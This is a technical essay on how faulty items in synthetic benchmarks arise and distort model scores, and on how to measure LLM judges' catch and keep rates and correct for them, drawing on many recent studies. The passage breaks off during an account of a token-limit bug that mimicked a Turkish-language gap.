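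These examples assume that the solver never matches a faulty key, but that assumption is often too strong. If a question has two valid answers, the solver may give the one in the key. If a model wrote a wrong key, the solver may make the same mistake. If the solver matches half of the faulty keys, the filter removes 25 of the 50 faulty items, and the faulty share rises to 11.6% instead of 21%. If the solver matched faulty keys as often as sound ones, the share would not change. Guo's counts imply that only about a fifth of the wrongly labeled images survived the strictest filter, because at least one of the 66 classifiers usually gave the wrong label.

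Giving the solver more attempts, such as the four in *DeepDive*, can raise or lower the share of faulty questions. Extra attempts raise it by removing more of the sound questions that the solver can sometimes answer, but lower it by giving the solver more chances to match a faulty key, which removes that question too.

Another check after the filter can remove many of the faults. If the judge's rates are the same on every item, checking before or after the filter gives the same final faulty share. In practice, a judge probably does worse on the questions that survive the filter, because a capable model has just failed them. A catch rate measured on ordinary drafts may therefore not hold after the filter.

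The 80% rule in *EvoBrowseComp* uses agreement among failed answers to find wrong answer keys, and some evidence suggests that this works when the agreement is nearly complete. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

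Weaker agreement is much less informative. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions and attractive wrong options. Discarding every question with a popular wrong answer would therefore also remove many good questions that expose a common mistake.

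### From faulty items to scores

A tested model's score combines its results on sound and faulty items. Let a be its accuracy on the sound items, and m the chance that it gives the keyed answer on a faulty item. Then:

observed accuracy = (1 − r)a + rm

Suppose 16.3% of items have faulty answer keys and a model never matches a faulty key. If it answers 90% of the sound items correctly, it scores 75.3%. Even if it answered all the sound items correctly, it would score only 83.7%.

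*TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished speaking, estimated such a ceiling for its test set. One listener checked 197 clips, and the results implied that 97.1% of the test labels were correct. The paper notes that a model scoring much higher than that would have to be agreeing with labeling errors. Its best model scored 86.1%, so wrong labels were not yet the main limit.

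Faulty items also make good models look more alike. If one model is 99% accurate on sound items and another is 95% accurate, the second makes five times as many mistakes on them. But if 5% of all items are faulty and neither model ever matches a faulty answer key, the models score 94.1% and 90.3%, and the second appears to make only 1.6 times as many mistakes.

The ranking stays the same as long as all models match faulty keys equally often. It can change if one model makes more of the same mistakes as the key. In the example below, model A is better on sound items, but model B often gives the same wrong answers as the key.

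| | Accuracy on sound items | Matches with faulty keys | Score if 5% are faulty | Score if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 10% | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 82% | 60% | 80.9% | 79.8% |

B overtakes A when its gain on the faulty items exceeds its loss on the sound ones. If r is the share of faulty items, this happens when r/(1 − r) is greater than A's lead on sound items divided by B's lead on faulty ones. Here those leads are 3 and 50 points, so the ranking flips once about 5.7% of items are faulty. If A led by only one point on sound items, 2% would be enough.

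Whether m could differ this much depends on how similar the models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models. For two closely related Llama models, it was 97%.

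These figures differ from m because they count only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a wrong key is one model's mistake, and a tested model errs on half of those questions. If its wrong answers match the key 60% of the time, m is 30%. A model closely related to the one that wrote the key might err on most of the same questions and match the key nearly every time, so m could plausibly be 60% or more. Open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do, which should make matches rarer.

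Subtracting a from the observed accuracy leaves r(m − a). Faulty items therefore raise a model's score only if the model matches faulty keys more often than it answers sound items correctly. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case by using one model's answers as the key to a whole test. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than that one and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. The same mechanism is involved in measured cases of self-bias, where a model has an advantage on a test it helped to make.

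### Significance tests on a faulty benchmark

Statistical tests offer limited protection against these distortions. Yuan and colleagues derive a formula in Appendix A of the BenchMaker paper for deciding whether one model is really better than another when some labels are wrong. They assume that a fraction K of the labels is corrupted and that both models agree with corrupted labels with the same probability, p. For true accuracies θA and θB, the expected scores are:

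score of A = (1 − K)θA + Kp

score of B = (1 − K)θB + Kp

Subtracting one from the other removes Kp and leaves (1 − K)(θA − θB). The difference has the same sign as the true difference, so the better model still has the higher expected score. The usual test then divides the observed difference by its standard error:

z = (sA − sB) / √{[sA(1 − sA) + sB(1 − sB)] / N}

Here sA and sB are the observed scores and N is the number of items. A z above about 1.64 means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if A were no better than B. The formula doesn't include K or p, so a user can apply it without knowing how many labels are wrong. The team concludes that a certain proportion of label noise will not affect the statistical significance of a ranking.

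That conclusion is too strong even under their assumptions. K drops out of the formula, but it still affects the scores that go into it. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 85% and 82% on 1,000 items. With perfect labels and typical results, z is 1.81 and the difference is significant. If 16.3% of the items are faulty and neither model matches their keys, the scores fall to 71.1% and 68.6%, and z falls to 1.22, which is not significant. The builder would need about 2,200 items to bring z back to 1.81. The test misses more real differences, but it doesn't become more likely to favor the wrong model.

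The assumption that both models have the same p is more serious. In the table above, A matches 10% of faulty keys and B matches 60%. With 10% faulty items and a benchmark of 5,000 items, B's lead of 2.3 points has a z of 2.8. That lead is statistically significant, although A is more accurate on the sound items. A larger benchmark would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because adding items reduces random error but not this bias.

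### Estimating the faulty share from a judge's verdicts

A builder who knows a judge's two rates can estimate the share of sound drafts from the pass rate, the fraction of all drafts that the judge passes. The pass rate is k times the share of sound drafts plus (1 − c) times the share of faulty ones. Solving for the share of sound drafts gives:

share sound = (pass rate + c − 1) / (k + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the weaker judge passed 91.8%. The correction gives (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168/0.21 = 80%, which is the true figure.

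The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the catch and keep rates because the denominator is so small. If the builder believed the catch rate was 20% instead of 25%, the estimated faulty share would be 26% instead of 20%. At 30%, it would be 16%. Using a keep rate of 97% instead of 96% would raise the estimate from 20% to 24%. For a judge with a catch rate of 90%, an error of five points in that rate moves the estimate by only about one point. When k and c add up to 100%, the denominator is zero and there is no solution. The judge then passes the same fraction of sound and faulty drafts, so its pass rate can't be used to estimate how many are faulty.

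Lee and colleagues developed their version of this correction for grading, where the unknown quantity is the share of a tested model's answers that are correct. They add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's rates as well as in the pass rate. The variance of the estimate is:

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + g² k(1 − k)/m₁] / (k + c − 1)²

Here P is the pass rate over n judged cases, g is the estimated share of sound cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases that people have labeled. Judging more cases shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the other two requires more human labels. A poor judge makes the denominator smaller, which enlarges all three terms. In simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals based on the raw pass rate almost always missed it.

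People could instead spend the same effort on reading a random sample and counting the sound cases. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this. If the judge's keep and catch rates are equal, both must be above 85% when half of the cases are sound, which is the most favorable proportion. They must be above 89% if 80% of cases are sound, and above about 96% if 95% are. None of seven recent judges met this condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

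An alternative called prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's pass rate over the whole set without estimating the two rates. It subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeded people's on a labeled sample. If the judge passed 92% of the sample and people passed 80%, the method subtracts 12 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

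Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following margins for a set in which 80% of drafts are sound and the keep rate is 96%. People label 200 randomly chosen drafts, and the judge assesses a practically unlimited number.

| Method | 95% margin, catch rate 25% | 95% margin, catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±17.2 points | ±3.6 points |
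| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.7 points | ±3.2 points |

Both corrections help with the strong judge. With the weak judge, neither improves on counting what people found in the 200 drafts, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is three times less precise.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the labeled sample has a different share of correct answers from the set of interest, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This advantage matters if a builder measures a judge once and uses the results for later batches. But the correction still requires the judge's keep and catch rates to be the same in both sets, and longer or vaguer questions could change those rates.

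Other methods use more of the available information. Jain and colleagues fitted the pass-rate equation to 14 judges and 14 feedback-writing models at once, with human labels for five of the writing models. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. They assume that each judge's rates are the same for every model it assesses, which would not hold for a judge that is lenient toward its own model family.

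*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the rates and the share of failures together, but uses the human labels to keep each rate within a plausible range. The method then looks for the combination within those ranges that best explains all the data. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When the researchers grouped the cases by the judge's confidence and set ranges for each group, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, a range that excludes the true rate introduces an error that more data will not remove.

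Their analysis also shows that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate (one minus the keep rate) matters more than an equal error in the catch rate. The ratio of the two effects is the share of good cases divided by the share of bad ones. If 5% of drafts are faulty, a one-point error in the keep rate matters as much as a 19-point error in the catch rate.

### What carries over from grading to admitting items

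*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* both cover judges that grade answers. The same algebra applies to judges that admit items, with "sound item" in place of "correct answer". However, a grader's verdicts only need to produce an accurate average, while an admitting judge's verdicts decide which items enter the benchmark. A builder can use the corrections to estimate that about 16% of the items are faulty, but not to identify them, so they stay in the benchmark and continue to affect its scores.

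The builder also has to apply the correction to the unfiltered drafts. The same judge has already passed every item in the filtered dataset, so the pass rate there is 100%. For the weaker judge in the example, the correction would then estimate that 119% of items are sound, which is impossible. The builder can estimate e from the unfiltered drafts and then use the residual error formula to find r. This requires keeping the rejected drafts, or at least a count of them.

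For the same reason, people have to label some rejected drafts as well as accepted ones. After a small pilot, Lee and colleagues choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label, which shortens their intervals. A builder can't select faulty drafts before someone has found them. But faults should be more common among the drafts the judge rejected, so the builder can label extra rejected drafts and weight the results by the pass rate.

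Finally, both methods treat human labels as correct. That may be reasonable for short answers with a reliable key, but for search questions, any faults that people overlook make the corrected estimate too optimistic.

### How many items people need to read

Suppose people check 100 randomly chosen items from a finished benchmark and find that eight are faulty. The best estimate of the residual error rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. With 32 faulty items out of 400, the interval is about 6% to 11%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many checked items.

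Estimating a catch rate takes even more work, since only faulty items count toward it. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 80 BenchMaker items by hand and considered six faulty, three for wrong labels and three for confusing questions. Their judge flagged five items, including three of those six, so its catch rate in this sample was 50%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 81%. If the team applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a much larger set with the same pass rate, uncertainty about the catch rate alone would leave the estimated faulty share anywhere from 5% to 22%. The 80 human verdicts already give a narrower range, from about 4% to 15%.

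Some builders may only want to know whether a benchmark has a serious problem. The chance of finding no faults in n random items is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reader needs about 3/r items:

| Residual error rate | Items to read for a 95% chance of seeing a fault |
|---|---|
| 16.3% | 17 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A sample of 50 items with no faults is therefore only weak evidence that a benchmark is sound, because a benchmark with nearly 6% faulty items would produce such a sample about 5% of the time. These numbers assume that the reader recognizes every fault. A reader who notices only half of them would need to check 119 items instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a fault in a benchmark with 5% faulty items.

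## Judges tested on items whose faults are known

A builder can use these formulas only after testing the judge on items whose faults are known. Some researchers have people label the faults in a sample of real drafts, and others plant faults themselves. Labels cover the mistakes that models make, but only those the labellers notice. The right verdict is certain when faults are planted, though a judge may spot them more easily than natural ones.

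### Extracted facts and relations

In Cho and Lee's test of extracted facts, the catch rate was about 90% and the keep rate was about 69%. Most other tests of this step use measures that don't convert easily into either rate.

*Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of relation extraction. Other models had read biomedical texts and listed relations, such as which drug caused which side effect. The judge received the text, a reference list of relations from human annotators, and the model's list, and had to report how many relations the model had listed and how many were correct. Its answer counted as right only if both numbers matched those of human evaluators.

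The judges did badly by this measure, with average match rates on three datasets ranging from 29% to 59%. GPT-4o-mini did best on each dataset, with 48%, 59% and 53%, and no other judge reached 50% on any of them. All eight judges were small or inexpensive models, most from 2024.

Some of the mismatches, however, are only counting mistakes. One response listed the side effects of the drug doxorubicin in three groups. People counted six relations, two of them correct. GPT-4o-mini also found two correct but counted three in total, apparently because it treated a group of four side effects as one. A judge that received one relation at a time, as in many pipelines, could not make this mistake. The measure can also hide errors, because a judge that accepts one false relation and rejects a true one still gets the right counts.

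When GPT-4 Turbo wrote its relations as structured data instead of free text, GPT-4o-mini's match rate rose from 43% to 67% on the side-effect dataset, but only from 47% to 54% on a dataset of drug interactions. Training on human verdicts also helped. After training on 500 labelled responses about side effects, the small model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 62% to 76% on relations between drugs and their biological targets. Many errors remained even though the judge had a reference list, which a judge deciding whether to add new facts to a dataset normally lacks.

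Some of these errors occur when the model expresses a relation in different words from the reference list. In one example, the reference list used the abbreviation "dex" and the model wrote "dexamethasone". The human evaluators accepted the relation, but the judge rejected it. A more lenient judge would get this right, but it would still have to distinguish between terms that the dataset treats as different. "Hepatic carcinoma" and "liver cancer" are the same disease, whereas the drug-target dataset treats "inhibitor" and "binder" as different relations, even though both words may describe the same drug.

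Relations missing from the reference list are also hard to score. The doxorubicin response mentioned DNA damage, but the reference list contained only heart damage and necrosis. The evaluators counted DNA damage as incorrect, whether or not the text supported it. Public databases have similar gaps. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) compared model-generated facts with statements in Wikidata, a public database. When the program matched names to the right Wikidata entries, more than 95% of the facts agreed with the database. But Wikidata had too few statements about who influenced whom to validate that relation automatically. Most failed validations occurred because the program chose the wrong entry among several with similar names, not because the facts were wrong.

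If the extractor misses a relation, the judge never receives it. The missing relation can hide a second answer, as in the case of Jonas Reth.

A statement can also be supported by its source and still be badly formed, so *GraphMERT* (2025), which extracts medical knowledge graphs, uses two measures. The first is whether the source text supports the statement. The second is whether a judge considers the statement a valid medical relation, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". According to the paper, counting malformed statements as reliable facts would inflate the first score.

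Without a source text or reference list, a judge has to rely on what it knows or can look up. *CREATE* (2026), which tests associative creativity, labelled 346 relations and compared gpt-oss-120b's verdicts with those labels. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.86. This is the average of the share of good items kept and the share of faulty items caught, so a judge can't raise it by passing everything. But the same score could mean that the judge kept 96% of good items and caught 76% of faulty ones, or the reverse.

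The most common errors involved little-known entities. For example, the judge called a statement about the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann a fabrication because it found no verifiable record of a musician named McPhail. Pipelines that generate search questions often choose obscure entities on purpose, so a judge that relies on memory would probably do worse on those questions.

Web search should reduce this problem, but the published figures don't show by how much. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base of 100 million statements that GPT-4.1 produced from memory. An automatic check of 1,000 statements rated 75.5% true and 19.5% false. People who checked 100 rated 75% true and 14% false. These totals are close, and with only 100 human verdicts the difference in false statements could be chance. But the judge and the people could still disagree about many individual statements.

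*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a more accurate knowledge base of 38 million statements. People rated 94.5% of 200 statements true and 2% false, while a judge with web search rated 92.8% of 1,000 true and 0.5% false. The gap in false ratings could mean that the judge missed three in four false statements. But the judge may have rated some of them "implausible", a separate category, and people found only four false statements.

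For the same evaluation, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that the share of statements judged true fell from 92.8% to 80% when the judge no longer saw a description of the entity each statement was about. Removing the descriptions did not make any statement less accurate, so a builder who omits them may lose many sound facts.

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) shows why a count of rejections can't replace labels. Two models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, checked 8,000 statements against a textbook, and the pipeline kept the 6,157 that both accepted. The paper calls the other 1,843 faulty, which would be right if both judges were perfect. But the counts would be the same if only 800 statements were faulty and the two judges together passed 37 of those and rejected 15% of the sound ones. In that case, 1,080 of the 1,843 rejected statements would be sound.

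Using ordinary code to check statements against the rest of a graph has limits too. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) planted false relations or objects in graphs used to answer questions. Its consistency check can test a statement only if the graph contains another route between the same entities or some other contradiction. In three sets of questions, the planted error led to a wrong answer that the check failed to detect in 98%, 41% and 43% of cases.

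### Questions, answers and feedback

Jain and colleagues measured the two rates in the most detail. The 14 models in their study both wrote and judged comments meant to help high-school students correct faulty Python programs. Experts labelled the 5,973 comments written by six of the models and considered 453 (7.5%) invalid. Roughly four in five of the invalid comments gave incorrect advice, and the rest referred to code that the student's program didn't contain.

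Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the test results and a corrected program from the model that wrote the comments. It had to find the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrections, and label each comment valid or invalid. Even with this material, most judges missed more than three-quarters of the invalid comments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, and the lowest keep rate, 83.8%. Out of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid, it would remove 40 invalid and 150 valid ones. A typical judge, with rates of about 25% and 96%, would remove 19 invalid and 37 valid ones. By the residual-error formula, 4.3% of the remaining comments would be invalid with Gemini and 5.9% with the typical judge. A builder who can easily generate more drafts may accept losing 113 more valid comments to remove 21 more invalid ones.

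Gemini could be better at telling valid comments from invalid ones, or it could simply be stricter. A measure from signal detection theory, called d′ ("d prime"), helps to separate these possibilities. It treats the judge as forming a noisy impression of each item's quality and rejecting the items below some threshold. If the impressions of sound and faulty items follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

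d′ = z(catch rate) − z(1 − keep rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge that can't tell sound items from faulty ones has a d′ of 0, and a judge with both rates at 95% has a d′ of 3.3. Rates of 96% and 25% give a d′ of 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give 1.07. Gemini was stricter, but by this measure it was no better at distinguishing the two kinds of comment. If the assumptions hold, builders could make a more lenient judge stricter and get a similar catch rate, but they would lose a similar number of valid comments.

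Combining the judges' votes helped only a little. A majority rule, which accepted a comment if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid, had a catch rate of 19.2%. Even the four-vote veto described earlier had a d′ of only 1.2.

Part of the reason is that 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures) looked valid to all 14 judges. Only 2% were caught by all 14. No voting rule could therefore catch more than about 74% of the invalid comments, and reaching that limit would mean rejecting any comment that even one judge rejected. Such a rule could also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, since only 58% of them were accepted by all 14 judges.

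The judges also gave no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, often because they did not reproduce the comment or its line number correctly. Under a majority rule, a missing verdict can leave a valid comment without enough votes. When the team used the majority rule to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing verdicts reduced it to 4.8 points. The veto counts only explicit objections, so missing verdicts had little effect on it, and its largest error was 2.8 points.

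The team's regression method estimates 42 unknowns from 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of a judge with a model. The unknowns are the share of valid comments for each of the 14 models and the two rates of each of the 14 judges. Without human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, because the method reproduced the judges' leniency. With labels for one model's comments, the method matched the veto, and with labels for five models' comments, its error was the 1.2 points reported earlier.

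A judge did better at finding badly written questions. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) noticed that some questions in two synthetic sets about technical manuals were incomplete or made no sense outside their original context. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate each question and its answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and kept only pairs that scored 10. Domain experts separately reviewed 100 pairs and considered 24 ill-formed. The judge removed 17 of those 24, or about 71%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 85%.

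The paper doesn't report what share of the sound pairs the judge kept, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The experts found 9 ill-formed pairs among 50 from the first set and 15 among 50 from the second, and the judge kept 74% and 68% of the full sets. If it caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs in each set, it kept about 83% of the sound pairs in the first and 85% in the second. The ill-formed share would then have fallen from 18% to 7% in the first set and from 30% to 13% in the second. These estimates could easily be off by ten points or more because the samples are small.

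The judge in this test received the question and answer but not the manual. It could flag vague or incomplete questions, which the experts were looking for, but it had no source for checking whether the answer was true. The 71% catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find wrong answer keys.

Bhushan and colleagues also tested a similar model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a grader that compared answers with the key. On 76 answers that a model wrote from memory, the grader rejected 39 of the 43 wrong ones and accepted 25 of the 33 right ones. On 35 answers that the model wrote when given relevant passages, the grader made only one mistake. These answers were shorter on average, and their human labels were more consistent.

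### Disguised clues and answer uniqueness

There seems to be no published test of how often a judge detects that obfuscating a clue has changed its meaning or allowed a second answer. Papers on this step mostly describe the checks, which gives some idea of which faults a judge could detect.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trains a medical search agent, has a model review its own obfuscated questions after every round of rewriting. The checklist includes whether the new wording is natural, whether any obvious names remain, whether the question is still too easy and whether it still has only one answer. The same model wrote the clues, so it may overlook readings other than the intended one.

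In *BMGQ* (2025), for example, "2003" becomes "in the early 21st century", and "the U.S. Secretary of State" becomes "a North American diplomatic authority", which could also describe a Canadian foreign minister. If most of several models can still answer the question, the pipeline makes it harder and a model checks again that the answer is unique. As with a difficulty filter, the models may start to fail because the question has become ambiguous rather than harder.

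*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) tests whether a model can identify a hidden answer from a table of facts about its immediate neighbours in a graph, with the names removed. Passing this test shows that the facts are enough to lead a model to the answer, but not that they fit only that answer, since a model may name the best-known of several entities that match. The pipeline also deliberately makes some outer clues vaguer so that each could refer to more entities, as in "a royal residence in southern England".

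A judge has an easier task if it can compare a question with the facts it was built from. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether models have forgotten particular facts, does this by having an independent model break each question back into single steps. The pipeline discards the question if the steps don't match the original facts or if they introduce another entity. This should detect many changes of meaning, although a model that breaks the question down as intended may overlook a second reading.

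The same pipeline has another model check whether each question has one clear answer. It rejects questions such as "Name a country associated with this person", because several countries would fit. A judge can detect that fault from the wording alone, but it would have to search to discover that Jonas Reth also fits the Korvald question. Good results on the first kind of fault would not show that a judge could catch the second.

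*CoverSynth* (2026) asks its judge to check for specific faults instead of general quality. The judge decides whether a question gives away the answer, names an intermediate entity that the searcher should have to find, or includes an unnecessary source. The prompt also covers borderline cases, such as an unexplained acronym that would remove a step if it were spelled out. Instructions like these should make verdicts more consistent, but labelled questions would be needed to check whether the verdicts are correct.

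*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has people make the final decision about whether an answer is unique. Several models suggest possible answers, and reviewers check whether any suggestion other than the stored answer satisfies every condition. This avoids relying on a model to judge each suggestion, but reviewers can still miss an answer that no model suggests.

Researchers could directly measure how well these checks work by planting faults. They could start with questions that fit exactly one entity in a database, loosen a clue until a second entity fits, and count how often the judge detects the ambiguity. Code could confirm the second answer, so the test would need little human labelling. The resulting catch rate for this step would apply only to alternative answers recorded in the database.

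### Faults that a builder can list in advance

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with planted faults. Its pipeline uses a model to imitate software tools, such as a flight-booking service, so that agents can practise with them. A judge checks whether each imitated response is correct, given the tool's specification and the request. In one example, it caught a tool accepting a start date later than the end date. The team wrote difficult test cases by hand, covering errors such as wrong data types and contradictory fields, and refined the judge until it reliably detected each type.

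The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0% but also nine overly strict verdicts, so "false positive" probably means a faulty response that the judge passed. If so, the judge passed no faulty responses.

The 698 cases come from two sets. For the first, the team built 200 cases, between two-thirds and three-quarters of them faulty, and the judge made three mistakes. Whether those were missed faults or wrong rejections, it caught at least about 98% of the faulty cases and accepted at least 94% of the sound ones. The other 498 cases are weaker evidence because the imitated tools had answered about 98% of them correctly, so passing every response would have scored about 98%, slightly higher than the judge's 97%.

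By contrast, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found that an automatic quality gate missed most of the defects people found in conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the gate flagged none of the conversations. Many of the defects showed only when a reader compared different parts of a conversation. For example, the agent might add something to the cart that the customer had not ordered, or fail to place an order after the customer confirmed it.

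The contrast may arise because judges catch faults that somebody can list in advance but miss faults that require them to work through the reasoning again. The ordering agent is poor evidence for this, however, because its gate never used the judge's quality scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent broke down or a fixed rule was violated. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, although it could also note a suspected bug.

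In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about 125. Of these, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring system had no category for such problems, so the judge recorded 113 of them under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects but the system lost the information.

That conclusion may be too favorable to the judge. The team sorted the notes by keyword without checking each one against a defect that a person had confirmed. The judge had written notes about 57% of the 220 conversations. In a separate sample of 80, two annotators found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). If the two sets are similar, most of the notes were about conversations in which people would see nothing wrong. Acting on every note would then have caught more defects but also blocked many sound conversations. The annotators missed defects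 too, which accounted for seven of their eight disagreements.

The table below shows the results that include both a keep rate and a catch rate. The d′ values are calculated from those rates, and the row for a typical judge uses round figures, 96% and 25%.

| Judge | Items | Faulty share | Keep rate | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee, judge of extracted facts | 240 facts | 32% | 69% | 90% | 1.7 |
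| Jain and colleagues, typical judge | 5,973 comments | 7.5% | 96% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same comments | 7.5% | 84% | 54% | 1.1 |
| Jain and colleagues, four-vote veto | Same comments | 7.5% | 96% | 31% | 1.2 |
| Bhushan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B as filter | 100 questions with answers | 24% | About 84% | 71% | 1.5 |
| Bhushan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B as grader | 76 answers from memory | 57% | 76% | 91% | 2.0 |
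| Castellani and colleagues | 200 constructed tool responses | 67–75% | At least 94% | At least 98% | About 4 |

The table fits the explanation fairly well. Judges have the lowest d′ on comments on student programs, which require them to work out what the program does and what the student intended. Their d′ is higher when they compare an answer with a key, which takes less reasoning, and highest when they compare a response with a detailed specification. *ClaimDB* also supports the explanation, using a task that requires a lot of reasoning. Its claims depend on combining many database records, too many to read, so a model has to write programs to check them. More than half of 30 models scored below 55%.

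But the studies differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. Castellani and colleagues refined their judge on types of error similar to those in the test, while Jain and colleagues used one general prompt. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones. The judges, the labellers and the standards for what counted as a fault also differed between studies. A fairer test would give one judge a single set of items containing both planted and natural faults, and none of these studies does that.

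Some evidence also shows that judges can disagree with people even when they are told in advance what to check. The judges in Laskar and colleagues' study had a list of correct relations and still often disagreed with people about how many matched. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models check chemistry answers for points that the question writers had listed. Three recent judges agreed with teaching assistants' labels only 76% to 79% of the time. Some disagreements may be the teaching assistants' mistakes, but the task was mostly to decide whether an answer contained a stated point.

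Judges seem to do best when they have a reliable reference to compare an item with, the criteria define exactly what counts as a match, and the pipeline acts on the verdict. This narrower explanation fits more of the results. A builder can often give the judge the source text to check extracted facts, or the original facts to check a rewritten question, but has no such reference for checking whether an answer is unique.

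### Newer judges

Most of the judges above are older models, so newer ones might do better. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion that people had already judged. On the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, the three models were right 70% to 80% of the time. These are overall accuracies, so they can't show whether catch rates have improved since the study by Jain and colleagues.

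On six of the seven sets that used rating scales, all three newer judges gave lower average ratings than people did. A builder therefore can't assume that a new judge will be too lenient, as most of the judges of student feedback were.

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared the three models with two classifiers that return probabilities without writing any reasoning. One of these, Jev, was about as accurate as the language models in many comparisons and cost far less. On the items Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96% of the language models' verdicts made the same error, even though Jev works differently. About 50% would have matched if the errors were unrelated.

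Sending uncertain items to a second judge helps less when both judges make the same errors. The team sent items that the cheaper models were unsure about to more expensive models from the same three developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Even with the best-performing confidence threshold, the combination was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the more expensive models repeated many of the same errors. Asking the cheaper models to reason for longer did not change the overall findings.

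## Experiments that change the checks or introduce a fault

Keep and catch rates describe a judge on its own. To learn how a check affects a finished dataset, researchers can add or remove it and compare the results, or introduce a fault into the data and see whether anything reveals it. Ballı introduced a fault by accident, and it produced a convincing but false finding.

### A token limit that looked like a language gap

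Ballı studied how well models judge faithfulness in Turkish and English. Each item had a correct answer and a wrong one, and the judge had to pick the more faithful one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote both answers in the Turkish pairs, which were about short encyclopedia passages. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, *HaluEval* (2023). The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2.

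The program used one setting to limit every reply to five tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but not for a model to write a paragraph. Most of DeepSeek's wrong answers stopped just after an opening such as "Of course".

GLM scored about 64% on the Turkish items and 96% on the English ones. Ballı read this gap as a weakness in Turkish, and further work seemed to confirm it. The gap first appeared with 50 items and remained with 500. The explanation was also plausible because GLM's developers had trained an earlier version mostly on Chinese and English text. In addition, the three judges' scores followed the order of their general ability in Turkish.

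Ballı then replaced DeepSeek with Gemini as the writer of the wrong answers. GLM scored 100% on Gemini's items and 61% on a set of 200 from DeepSeek. Ballı concluded that GLM had particular difficulty with DeepSeek's writing and made this the study's central result.

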